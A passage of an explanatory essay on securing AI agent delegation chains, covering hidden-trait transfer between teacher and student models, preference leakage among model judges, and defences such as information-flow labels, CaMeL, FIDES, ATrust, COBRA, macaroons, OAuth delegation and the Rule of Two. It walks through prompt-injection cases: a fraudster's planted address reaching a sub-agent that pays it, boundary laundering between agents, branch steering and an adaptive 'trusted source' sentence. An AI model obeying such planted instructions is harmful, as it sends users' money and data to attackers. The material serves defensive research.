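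In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge contests between the copies. If GPT-4o says that its own student won 60% of the contests and Gemini says that the same student won 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two judges:

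| Pair of judges | Mistral student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but it appears only in the pairs that include Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences. Each would then favour the other's student as much as its own, and the score would not detect this bias. The score compares judges with each other, not with a correct answer, so a low score doesn't prove that two judges are impartial and a high one doesn't prove that either is wrong.

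Leakage increased with the share of the student's training data that came from a model related to the judge. In an oversight chain, a model might write the training data for its successor and then help decide whether the successor is good enough. The older model's approval would partly reflect how well the successor had learned to resemble it.

### What a filter's approval certifies

The filter in the number experiments correctly confirmed that the lists contained only numbers, but this did not show that the lists were safe to train on. Like the reviewer of Thompson's compiler, the filter checked the text but not the process that would turn the text into a working system.

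A stricter filter helps up to a point. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) banned whichever character a biased teacher overused, then let the teacher write again. In 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format, the teacher began to overuse something else. Their widest ban cut the trait's transfer to a student by three quarters, but the remaining transfer came from data that had passed the filter.

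Inspecting the data alone could not settle the question, because the effect also depends on the student and the training method. Feng and colleagues got both their 3% and their 87% results from datasets of the same size, with lists generated by the same kind of teacher. They recommend that auditors of synthetic data consider how developers will use it. An auditor would then approve a dataset for a particular base model and training method, and the approval would lapse if either changed.

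Developers can also examine the student. Comparing it with a control student, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* did, works well if they know which trait to ask about. For cases where they don't, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the changes in a student's weights after training on several datasets from the same teacher. The tasks vary between datasets but the hidden trait does not, so whatever the changes have in common points to the trait. The researchers recovered animal preferences this way and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. Someone would still have to decide whether a shared change was dangerous or harmless.

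Iterated amplification comes close to the conditions in which subliminal learning is strongest, because the model that supplies the subanswers and the model that learns from them are successive versions of the same network. Training each successor from a different base model would probably weaken subliminal learning. It would not prevent preference leakage, since the students in the preference leakage experiment came from different developers than their teachers and still picked up traits that judges related to those teachers scored highly.

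## Keeping provenance attached to content

In the subliminal learning experiments, nobody could tell from the number lists which kind of model had written them. Similarly, once the assistant had saved the fraudster's bank details to the shared drive, nobody could tell from the details themselves where they had come from. When inspection can't show whether content is safe to use, software can record where the content came from and use that record to limit how it can be used. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and they developed it for ordinary programs long before language models.

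Every value in such a system carries a label. One part of the label gives the value's integrity, meaning how far the system trusts it. If a program makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* takes the lower of their integrity levels, and an action *a* may use a value only if that value meets the level *R*(*a*) that the action requires:

- *I*(*z*) = min(*I*(*x*), *I*(*y*))
- *a* may use *z* only if *I*(*z*) ≥ *R*(*a*)

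Most systems for AI agents have just two levels, trusted and untrusted.

The idea goes back to a 1977 report by Kenneth Biba on secure computer systems. For a program *s* and a file *o*, Biba's strict integrity rule is:

- *s* may read *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*)
- *s* may write to *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*)

In words, a program may not take in anything less trustworthy than itself, or change anything more trustworthy than itself. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, describes the purpose as keeping low-integrity data from influencing actions that need higher-integrity inputs. Applied literally, the first rule would forbid a trusted assistant to read a stranger's email. Biba also described a looser version, in which the program may read less trustworthy data but its own level then falls to min(*I*(*s*), *I*(*o*)). Under that version, an assistant could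 read the email but could not make a payment afterwards. Much recent work on agents is meant to avoid this loss.

Integrity labels guard against inward failures. To guard against outward ones, labels can also record confidentiality, usually as the set of people who may read a value. A value made from two documents is then open only to people who may read both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose inbox holds sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't entitled to see the figures. The permitted readers of a reply that draws on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking.

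### An address that keeps its label

Suppose a stranger emails the purchasing manager, posing as a supplier, and gives a new address for correspondence. With labels, the address would travel through the firm like this:

| Step | Integrity of the address |
|---|---|
| The mail tool returns the message | Untrusted, because anyone can write to the manager |
| The assistant summarises the day's mail | Untrusted, because the summary draws on the message |
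| The assistant saves the summary to the shared drive | Untrusted, because the file keeps the label |
| The sub-agent rewrites the summary as a contact list | Untrusted, because the list draws on the file |
| The sub-agent tries to send a private contract to the address | The file tool requires a trusted recipient and refuses |

Software that the models can't edit keeps the label outside the text, so this works even if the summary doesn't mention the email. The software gives a model's output the lowest label of anything the model had read, so it doesn't have to work out which words influenced the summary.

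That caution can also make trusted data untrusted. If the contact list also contains twenty addresses from the firm's own records, and the whole list has one label, all twenty become untrusted too. Engineers call this label creep. Giving each entry its own label avoids it when ordinary software assembles the list, but not when a model that has read everything writes it.

### Planning before reading

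In 2023 Willison proposed having two models, so that the one making decisions never reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe this two-model pattern, which works roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use.
2. Software fetches the untrusted text and stores it in a variable. The planning model receives the variable's name but not its contents.
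3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the text and extracts or summarises what the plan calls for. Software stores the answer in another variable.
4. The planning model puts that variable's name in a tool call, and software fills in the contents when the tool runs.

Planted text can distort the quarantined model's answer, but it can't change which tools run. This guarantee is narrow. If the manager asks for the contract to be sent to the address in the supplier's latest email, the planning model will correctly arrange that, and the software will fill in the fraudster's address.

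CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a check for such cases:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a complete program in a restricted form of Python, before anything fetches untrusted data.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model wherever the program needs something from untrusted text.
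3. The interpreter records where each value came from, which other values it depends on, and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy, for example that private data may go only to people authorised to read it.

The guarantee is now that the agent can take only actions that the program contains, and that each action must satisfy the policy for the data it uses. The manager's program would still try to send the contract to the fraudster, but the policy would block that recipient. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the choice of Python because its flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove where information can go, and recommends a purpose-built language.

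Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise the first tests of CaMeL as showing a large gain in security for a comparatively modest loss of completed tasks. Later tests found larger losses. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Zhang and Lu (2026) also tested CaMeL in *ATrust*, a paper on a rival defence. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 email, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 70.9% to 33.9%.

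The planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, which explains part of the loss. For instance, if nobody has documented that a search returns a list of dates and prices, the program may look for the price in the wrong place. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions for every tool to get reasonable performance. Better documentation and better models will reduce this loss. They can't help when the task depends on untrusted instructions, such as a request to work through a colleague's emailed checklist, because the planning model can't plan steps it isn't allowed to read.

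### Labels in the planner

FIDES, from a team at Microsoft, lets the planning model decide one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the procedure:

1. Each tool labels its results for integrity and confidentiality, field by field if necessary.
2. If adding a result to the planning model's context would lower the context's integrity or make it more confidential, software stores the result in a variable. The model reads everything else directly.
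3. The planning model can have a quarantined model answer a question about a variable. The answer goes into a new variable with the combined label.
4. The planning model can also open a variable and read it, but the label then applies to its whole context and to every decision it makes afterwards.
5. Before each tool call, software checks the labels. A consequential action needs trusted inputs, and data may go only to permitted readers.

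A policy can treat each input to a tool differently. For example, when the assistant sends a message, the policy might require a trusted recipient but allow text from the open web.

FIDES guarantees that no labelled value goes directly where the policy forbids, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls, or in what order. A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a version for agents, whose models answer partly at random. It requires that two runs that start out alike to an observer also give compatible probabilities for what the observer sees later, with an allowance for programs that never finish. Costa and colleagues judged full noninterference too restrictive, because it would disallow most tool calls with publicly visible effects once an agent had read anything secret.

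Researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and never with the checks on. These counts leave out cases that the researchers considered wrongly scored or harmless. The zero also depends on the data labels, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result therefore shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but not how often people will get them right.

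The share of tasks completed without attacks was:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without the label checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. Hiding data in variables recovered only about 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the checks. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same checks grew from 8 points to 16. Many of the banking failures were deliberate refusals of tasks such as reading a file and following the payment instructions in it. The firm's sub-agent followed instructions of this kind when it used the fraudster's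 account number.

### Labels that stop at a boundary

Several agents can each run CaMeL correctly and still fail as a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave one agent a database of job applicants, another the firm's messaging tools, and a third the job of coordinating them. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well.

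The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, because neither planning model read the planted text. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its message to the messaging agent, which treated that message as its user's request. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote a program that sent the data to both recipients. These agents were designed to keep track of where text came from, but the origin was lost between them, as it is in ordinary delegation chains. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

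The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so anything derived from that output must be passed as a variable with its provenance record intact. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

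Most of the improvement came from older models. Without any protection, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. A firm using those models would have gained almost no security on this benchmark and completed fewer tasks. The case for the stricter design is that its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the benchmark contains. The researchers warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as immunity, because stronger attacks adapted to their target have worked against every leading model in a large test.

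An agent also passes work to its own later tasks through files and memory. *Trident* (2026) treats anything an earlier agent task wrote as untrusted when a new task begins. The summary on the shared drive would therefore stay untrusted at the end of the month, even if the firm had lost the original email.

### Early deployments

Microsoft has begun adding FIDES to products as an option that developers must switch on. On 20 May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. Its example is an agent that reads bug reports on GitHub, where anyone can post one. A report may cause the model to open a file of passwords, but the file's contents are labelled private, so the tool for posting public comments then won't run, whether or not the model detects the attack.

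GitHub's server for agents can now label what it returns too, and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot has experimental support for checking those labels, though so far only for selected GitHub tools.

Microsoft acknowledges several limits. An unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, so forgetting a label removes the protection without warning. The company has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would make many agents useless until somebody had labelled every tool. Label creep is another problem, because one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it from the context. A blocked action can go to the user for approval, but the current version shows the user little of the information behind the refusal.

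### Who may endorse

An agent that refused all untrusted content would be safe but of little use, because legitimate information, such as an invoice or a supplier's new address, often comes from outside the firm. Some person or system must therefore be able to raise the trust label on content, which is endorsement in its strictest form. Whoever or whatever has that power can undo every guarantee above.

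The easiest method is to have another model read the content and classify it as clean. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted after a standard prompt injection detector has passed it, but caution that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The label "trusted" would then mean only that the detector had found nothing. The detector would also become a new trusted intermediary, and an attacker who got past it would gain more than before, because every later check would accept the label.

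*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) proposes a better standard, under which an attacker may be able to make an endorsement fail but must never be able to get a value of their choosing accepted. In its example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds a name in a forum post. Asking a second model whether the name is right fails the standard, because an attacker can invent a package name that contains a persuasive message.

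The firm could meet this standard by comparing the emailed account number with the one in the supplier's signed contract. A fraudster could cause a mismatch but could not make a false number match. But a genuine change of account would also fail the check, and a person would then have to confirm it by some other route. This is probably acceptable for payments, since suppliers rarely change banks.

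Other systems limit how much an endorsement covers. In *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' memory, each confirmation applies only to one exact value and one exact tool, so confirming an address for sending catalogues would not permit the agent to send contracts there. *Trident* allows untrusted values in some parts of an action but not others. An agent may take the amount of a payment from an emailed invoice, up to a cap, but the recipient has to be trusted. A false invoice could still inflate the payment up to the cap, but could not redirect it to an untrusted recipient.

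FIDES can also restrict the form of an answer. Suppose the assistant needs to know whether any of today's emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, and a policy can then let the planning model act on the answer. An attacker can influence the answer but can't fit an instruction into it. Costa and colleagues reasonably consider an attack through a single bit unlikely. But restricting an answer to one bit doesn't limit the harm a wrong answer can do. If the question is whether a director has approved a payment, a false yes is enough to let a fraudulent payment through.

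The user can also endorse values, and knows things no tool can look up. But people who get many approval requests grant nearly all of them, so designers have to save these requests for the few values that matter.

### Admitting what the task needs

The strict designs do worst when the agent needs instructions from outside content to know what to do next. For example, a website may require a code from an email, or a form may specify which document to attach. AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 such tasks, in which legitimate outside instructions appear alongside planted ones. Zhang and Lu found that CaMeL completed none of them in ordinary conditions with any of five models.

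Their own system, ATrust, puts a small trained model in charge of endorsement:

1. At the start, only the user's request is trusted.
2. When a tool returns something, the admission model splits it into pieces and marks each piece as related or unrelated to the task, in the light of everything trusted so far.
3. ATrust condenses the related pieces and adds them to the trusted material.
4. The agent chooses its next action using the enlarged trusted material, and the process repeats.

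The admission model doesn't look for malice. An advertisement and an attack both count as unrelated, and both stay out. Results with GPT-4o were:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 33.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ATrust | 79.1% | 1.2% | 63.3% | 4.4% |

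The completion figures are for runs without attacks. ATrust completed more tasks than the undefended agent on both benchmarks, probably because it also removed distracting text. It did not improve on the undefended agent with every model; with GPT-4o-mini, for instance, it completed slightly fewer tasks.

Whether 4.4% is low enough depends on what the agent can do. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 emails. That may be tolerable for an agent that compiles reading lists, but not for one that pays suppliers.

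Attacks also succeed more often when attackers know about the defence. Zhang and Lu added a sentence to the planted text saying that its sources were trusted and useful. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, this alone raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%. The sentence would not have affected a system that tracked origins in software, since a claim of trustworthiness doesn't change where text came from. When Zhang and Lu replaced the trained admission model with a much larger general-purpose one, 35.1% of the attacks succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on training that used only 1,030 examples.

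Each admission also affects the next one, because the model judges new text against everything it has already admitted. This helped on average, and successful attacks rose from 3.6% to 14.0% when the researchers kept the trusted material limited to the user's request. But it is also a clear case of transitive trust, because one false statement that gets in could make a second one look relevant.

Relevance is the wrong test for the firm's problem, because a message with a supplier's new account number is highly relevant to the manager's request to pay the suppliers. ATrust is a good way to decide what an agent should read, and a firm could use it for that while keeping a strict label check on payments, credentials and private files.

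### Where labels run out

A correctly labeled statement can still be false. If a thief takes over a real supplier's mailbox, the thief's emails will pass every check on their sender, and a firm that trusts the supplier's mail will trust them too. Labels also don't stop untrusted text from distorting other text. Costa and colleagues point out that a planted instruction can make a summary empty without causing any forbidden action. In their design, showing an answer to the user doesn't count as a consequential action, so the manager might read a misleading summary and type the fraudster's account number into her next request. The system would then fully trust the number as the user's own words. A design can reduce this risk by displaying the source beside the answer, but it can't trace the number from the summary she reads to the request she types.

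Labels can also be wrong from the start. Microsoft reports that GitHub's server labels everything from a private repository as trusted. This is a sensible first approximation because outsiders can't write there directly, but employees paste in customers' messages and copy code from the web, and the server labels that material trusted too. The firm's shared drive would have the same problem when the firm introduced labels, since nobody recorded where ten years of files came from.

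The hardest cases arise when the user's request leaves a choice to untrusted data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't know in advance what will appear, so it writes a program with branches for many possibilities, about 40 on average compared with four in AgentDojo. The agent retained at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected agents. It was also vulnerable to branch steering, in which an attacker changes what the agent sees so that it takes a harmful branch of its own plan. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it, because the plan includes closing cookie notices.

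Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that such attacks worked 87.8% of the time against this version of CaMeL, nearly as often as against an ordinary agent (90.5%). Their system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent sees anything, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. COBRA blocked every attack in their benchmark and kept 97% of the completed tasks. They designed the benchmark to test COBRA's own protections, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four benchmarks by other teams.

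COBRA limits the harm that a false observation can cause, but it doesn't establish whether what the agent saw was true. If the manager asks the assistant to pay whichever supplier has sent a final reminder, a fake reminder can still determine which supplier gets paid, but the money can go only to an account provided by her or a trusted record. When a necessary value or condition can come only from untrusted content, COBRA asks the user before it starts.

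## Limiting what an intermediary can pass on

Labels protect a firm only if someone knew enough to apply them correctly. But the firm can limit the harm an intermediary does without knowing whether the content it relays is good. It can give the intermediary less authority, separate abilities that are dangerous together, or check the result at the point of use.

### Authority that can only shrink

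The holder of one of Hardy's capabilities can pass it to someone else. This suits delegation chains, but it could also give too much power to the parties along them. Designers therefore add a rule, called attenuation, that authority can shrink but never grow when one party passes it to another.

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) enforce this rule with simple cryptography. A macaroon is a token that contains a signature and a list of restrictions, called caveats. Any holder can add a caveat and pass the token on without contacting the service that issued it, but no holder can remove existing caveats.

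The signature relies on a keyed digest, written H(*k*, *m*), which is a short code that only someone with the key *k* can compute from the message *m*. The digest doesn't reveal *k*. The service starts with a secret key *K* and a random identifier *n*, and each digest becomes the key for the next.

Suppose that at 10:00 the firm's shared drive gives the assistant the right to read one folder for ten minutes. The assistant passes part of this right to a sub-agent, which passes part of it to a tool that extracts text from scanned invoices:

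| Holder | Caveat added | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | *c*₁: read only, Invoices folder, before 10:10 | *s*₁ = H(H(*K*, *n*), *c*₁) |
| Sub-agent | *c*₂: May's invoices, before 10:05 | *s*₂ = H(*s*₁, *c*₂) |
| Text extractor | *c*₃: invoice 17, before 10:02 | *s*₃ = H(*s*₂, *c*₃) |

The extractor receives *n*, the three caveats and *s*₃. When it requests a file, the drive recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with *s*₃. To remove *c*₃, the extractor would have to present *s*₂, which it can't work out from *s*₃. It could add the caveat "before 10:30", but this would achieve nothing because the drive requires every caveat to hold. An attacker who took over the extractor could read one invoice for two minutes.

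A caveat can also require proof from another service. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a forum lets a user read one piece of stored data only if an authentication service confirms that he is logged in as Bob. The storage service needs no arrangement with the authentication service and never learns Bob's name.

Macaroons have some drawbacks. Anyone who steals one can use it, unless a caveat limits who may use it or from where. Only the issuing service can check the signature, because the check needs *K*, and anyone with *K* could make unrestricted tokens. Attenuation is also optional. If the assistant passes on its own macaroon unchanged, the sub-agent can read the whole folder for the full ten minutes. Having ordinary software narrow the authority at each handoff is therefore safer than leaving this to a model.

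### Naming the requester and the actor

A macaroon limits what its holder may do, but it need not record whom the holder is acting for. OAuth, which many online services use to let one program act for a user of another, has a standard for recording this. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange the token it received for a new one suited to the next service in the chain.

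An assistant can act for a purchasing manager by impersonation or by delegation. If it impersonates her, the next service can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the token names the manager as the person represented and the assistant as the current actor. If the assistant then delegates to a sub-agent, the sub-agent becomes the current actor, and the token can keep the assistant's name as a record of an earlier step. A payment service could use these names to let the manager pay anyone but let her sub-agent pay only existing suppliers. Lampson and colleagues' compound principals allowed the same kind of rule.

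The standard leaves several gaps. A service must base its decision on the current actor and ignore the earlier ones, which are listed only for information, so it can't refuse a request because of an untrusted party two steps back. The new token may have a narrower scope than the old one, but the standard doesn't require this, and cancelling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

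### Forwarding a token

Many MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools, stand between an agent and another online service, such as a calendar. The agent's client gives the server a token, and the server must then log in to the calendar. The easiest solution for a programmer is to have the server forward the same token.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how this can create a confused deputy. The calendar may process the request as if the server had checked the token, or as if the request were the server's own, when the server has only passed it along. Someone with a stolen token could then send requests through the server, and the calendar's logs might show the wrong party. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can also use it at the others.

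The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol forbids a server from forwarding a client's token to the service behind it. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for its own use, and to have a separate token for any service behind it. But the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the whole authorisation system optional. Some developers have also found the ban hard to follow. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, a problem report for one open-source server, describes software that forwards the client's token, and warns that the permitted alternative has problems too.

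peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's Identity Crisis*, objected that the version current at the time banned forwarding but offered no standard way for a server to log in to the service behind it. This is a fair complaint, because a developer in that position may give the server one powerful credential to use for everybody. The server would then be in the same position as Tymshare's compiler.

A user who means to approve one client can similarly end up approving every client that connects through the same server. Some servers use the same identity with the service behind them for every client. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may remember the approval and skip its consent screen the next time, even if the next client belongs to an attacker. The protocol's guidance therefore requires such servers to ask for consent separately for each client.

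### Testing the limits on delegation

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, start from the assumption that an attacker may completely control what a model writes. They set five goals for a system of agents:

- A hijacked agent can't use more authority than it received.
- Each handoff can only narrow authority.
- A stolen credential is useless to any program except the one it was issued to.
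- Someone can promptly revoke a compromised agent's authority.
- Every privileged action is traceable to a delegation chain.

They derived eight requirements from these goals, such as short-lived credentials and enforcement outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, met none of them by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a test on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add these protections themselves. MCP met some of the requirements but has no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next. Developers often omit even the protections that MCP offers. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 public MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication.

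They then built a broker, a program that issues a narrower token at each handoff, ties it to the receiving agent's identity and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary shared credential could perform all 8,100 possible actions. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5, which is the average size of the task it received. The simulation therefore confirms that the broker works as designed, but not that real tasks can be so narrow. The simulation used no live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

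The broker also depends on verified identity, which Dantuluri and Sundi state as an assumption. A stolen token failed when another program presented it, but worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The firm therefore has to trust whatever system issues and checks those identities, and that system becomes another intermediary.

Narrow tokens may still allow an agent to combine permitted actions in a harmful way, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a list of forbidden combinations. A scope consists of the permitted resources *R*, action types *A* and classes of data *D*, together with the forbidden combinations *X*. At each handoff, software combines the sender's scope with the scope for the receiver's role:

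(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Permissions can therefore only shrink and prohibitions can only accumulate. Muruaga proves that, if software also carries forward the running total of potential damage, a compromised agent can never reach more than the agent before it in the chain, though it may still reach just as much.

Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, so the results don't depend on whether the model would have resisted. The attacks came from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent:

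| Attack | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: altering records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The zeros depend on the list of forbidden combinations being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of InjecAgent's data thefts succeeded. The limits also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed on AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. The system tracks earlier actions only within a session, so an attacker can have the agent read a file in one session and send it in another. This gap matters for the office assistant because its work already spans several sessions.

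### Misuse within the permitted scope

The 60.4% in the last row are attacks that need only one action, which the agent has permission to take. Limits on scope don't address these attacks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about credentials, which may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. If the sub-agent's job is to pay suppliers, its token has to allow payments, so it also allows a payment to the fraudster.

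Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocked a confused deputy attack. The broker can block such attacks only when the attacker wants something outside the agent's grant, because it checks the restrictions in the token and has no information about why the agent is making the request.

The firm could further restrict the token to payments to accounts on a list. This would stop the fraudster as long as the new account number could not get onto the list through an email. But somebody has to maintain the list, and this approach is hard to apply to less predictable work. For a token to allow only the correct action, someone would have to know that action in advance, which would leave the agent little to decide.

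### Keeping three abilities apart

Some designs limit which abilities an agent can have at the same time. Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to tell an agent with all three what to take and where to send it. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

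Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) develops this into a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's outward channel because it includes actions such as payments, so Meta's rule covers inward failures as well as leaks. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

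Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It could work in a test environment with no real data. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The rule is attractive because nobody has to judge the content. Applying it would also have exposed the danger of giving Claude both memory and web browsing.

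But designers still have to decide which inputs are trustworthy, and that decision can reintroduce unintended transitivity. A close friend may forward a stranger's message or lose control of their mailbox. In the office example, the assistant reads untrusted mail in one session, and the sub-agent makes payments in another using the firm's own files. If the designer counts those files as trustworthy, both sessions can satisfy the rule and the fraudster still gets paid. To prevent this, the designer must either use labels that persist between sessions or treat the shared drive as untrusted.

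A more common objection is that useful agents often need all three properties. The purchasing manager wants an assistant that reads suppliers' mail, consults private accounts and pays bills. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, including background work where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Approval is also a weak safeguard when people must give it often, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed.

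Designers can sometimes avoid the conflict by changing an agent's abilities partway through a job. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This works for research but not for paying bills, where the same step requires both private data and an outward action. Designers can still use the rule to find the step that most needs a person's attention. Meta also hopes oversight agents will eventually take over some approvals, but the safety of those steps would then depend on a monitor model.

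### Checking at the endpoint

A firm can worry less about its intermediaries if it can check the result after they finish. Saltzer, Reed and Clark made the classic case for this in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), a paper on computer networks. They considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network, a disk, the copying software or a computer's memory might corrupt the file. Even with a perfect network, the only complete check is to compare a checksum of the original file with one computed from the copy on the destination disk.

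"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked data on every link between its gateways, the computers that joined one part of the network to another. Programmers assumed that this made the whole path reliable. The link checks worked correctly, but they didn't cover data while it was in a gateway's memory, and one gateway had a fault that occasionally swapped two bytes there. The fault damaged parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair them by comparing the files with old printouts.

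Saltzer, Reed and Clark saw value in checks along the way, which can catch errors early and save repeated work, but argued that they can't replace the final check. The same is true of AI systems. Filters and monitors may reduce the number of bad payments that reach the bank, but the account number still needs to be checked there.

Signatures on content are one form of endpoint check, but they don't cover text that an AI agent has rewritten. If an assistant summarizes a supplier's signed invoice, for example, the payment software has to take the account number from the signed file, not the summary. The signature also can't show that the supplier still has sole control of its key.

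Endpoint checks can even deal with Thompson's tampered compiler. David A. Wheeler set out the method, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. To check a suspect compiler against its source code, someone does the following:

1. Compile the source with a second, independently made compiler. The result is a new program that should behave like the suspect compiler, although its bytes will differ.
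2. Use that new program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, and compiling the same source always gives the same output, the two results will be identical. Thompson's hidden changes would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler had been tampered with to match. The second compiler doesn't have to be fast or free of other faults.

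This is a good answer to Thompson's warning that you can trust only code you wrote yourself, because the person doing the check needn't have written either compiler. But a match shows only that the compiled program corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read the source to find out whether it does anything harmful.

The method doesn't carry over directly to language models, because it needs a single correct output. Two honest models will summarise a contract in different words, so a difference between their summaries proves little. Different models also often make the same mistakes, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

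Some AI output has properties that software can check exactly. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, regardless of which model wrote it, although a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Software can also compare a message's recipient with an approved address, character by character, much as OpenAI's check does with web addresses. Neither check establishes whether the address should have been approved.

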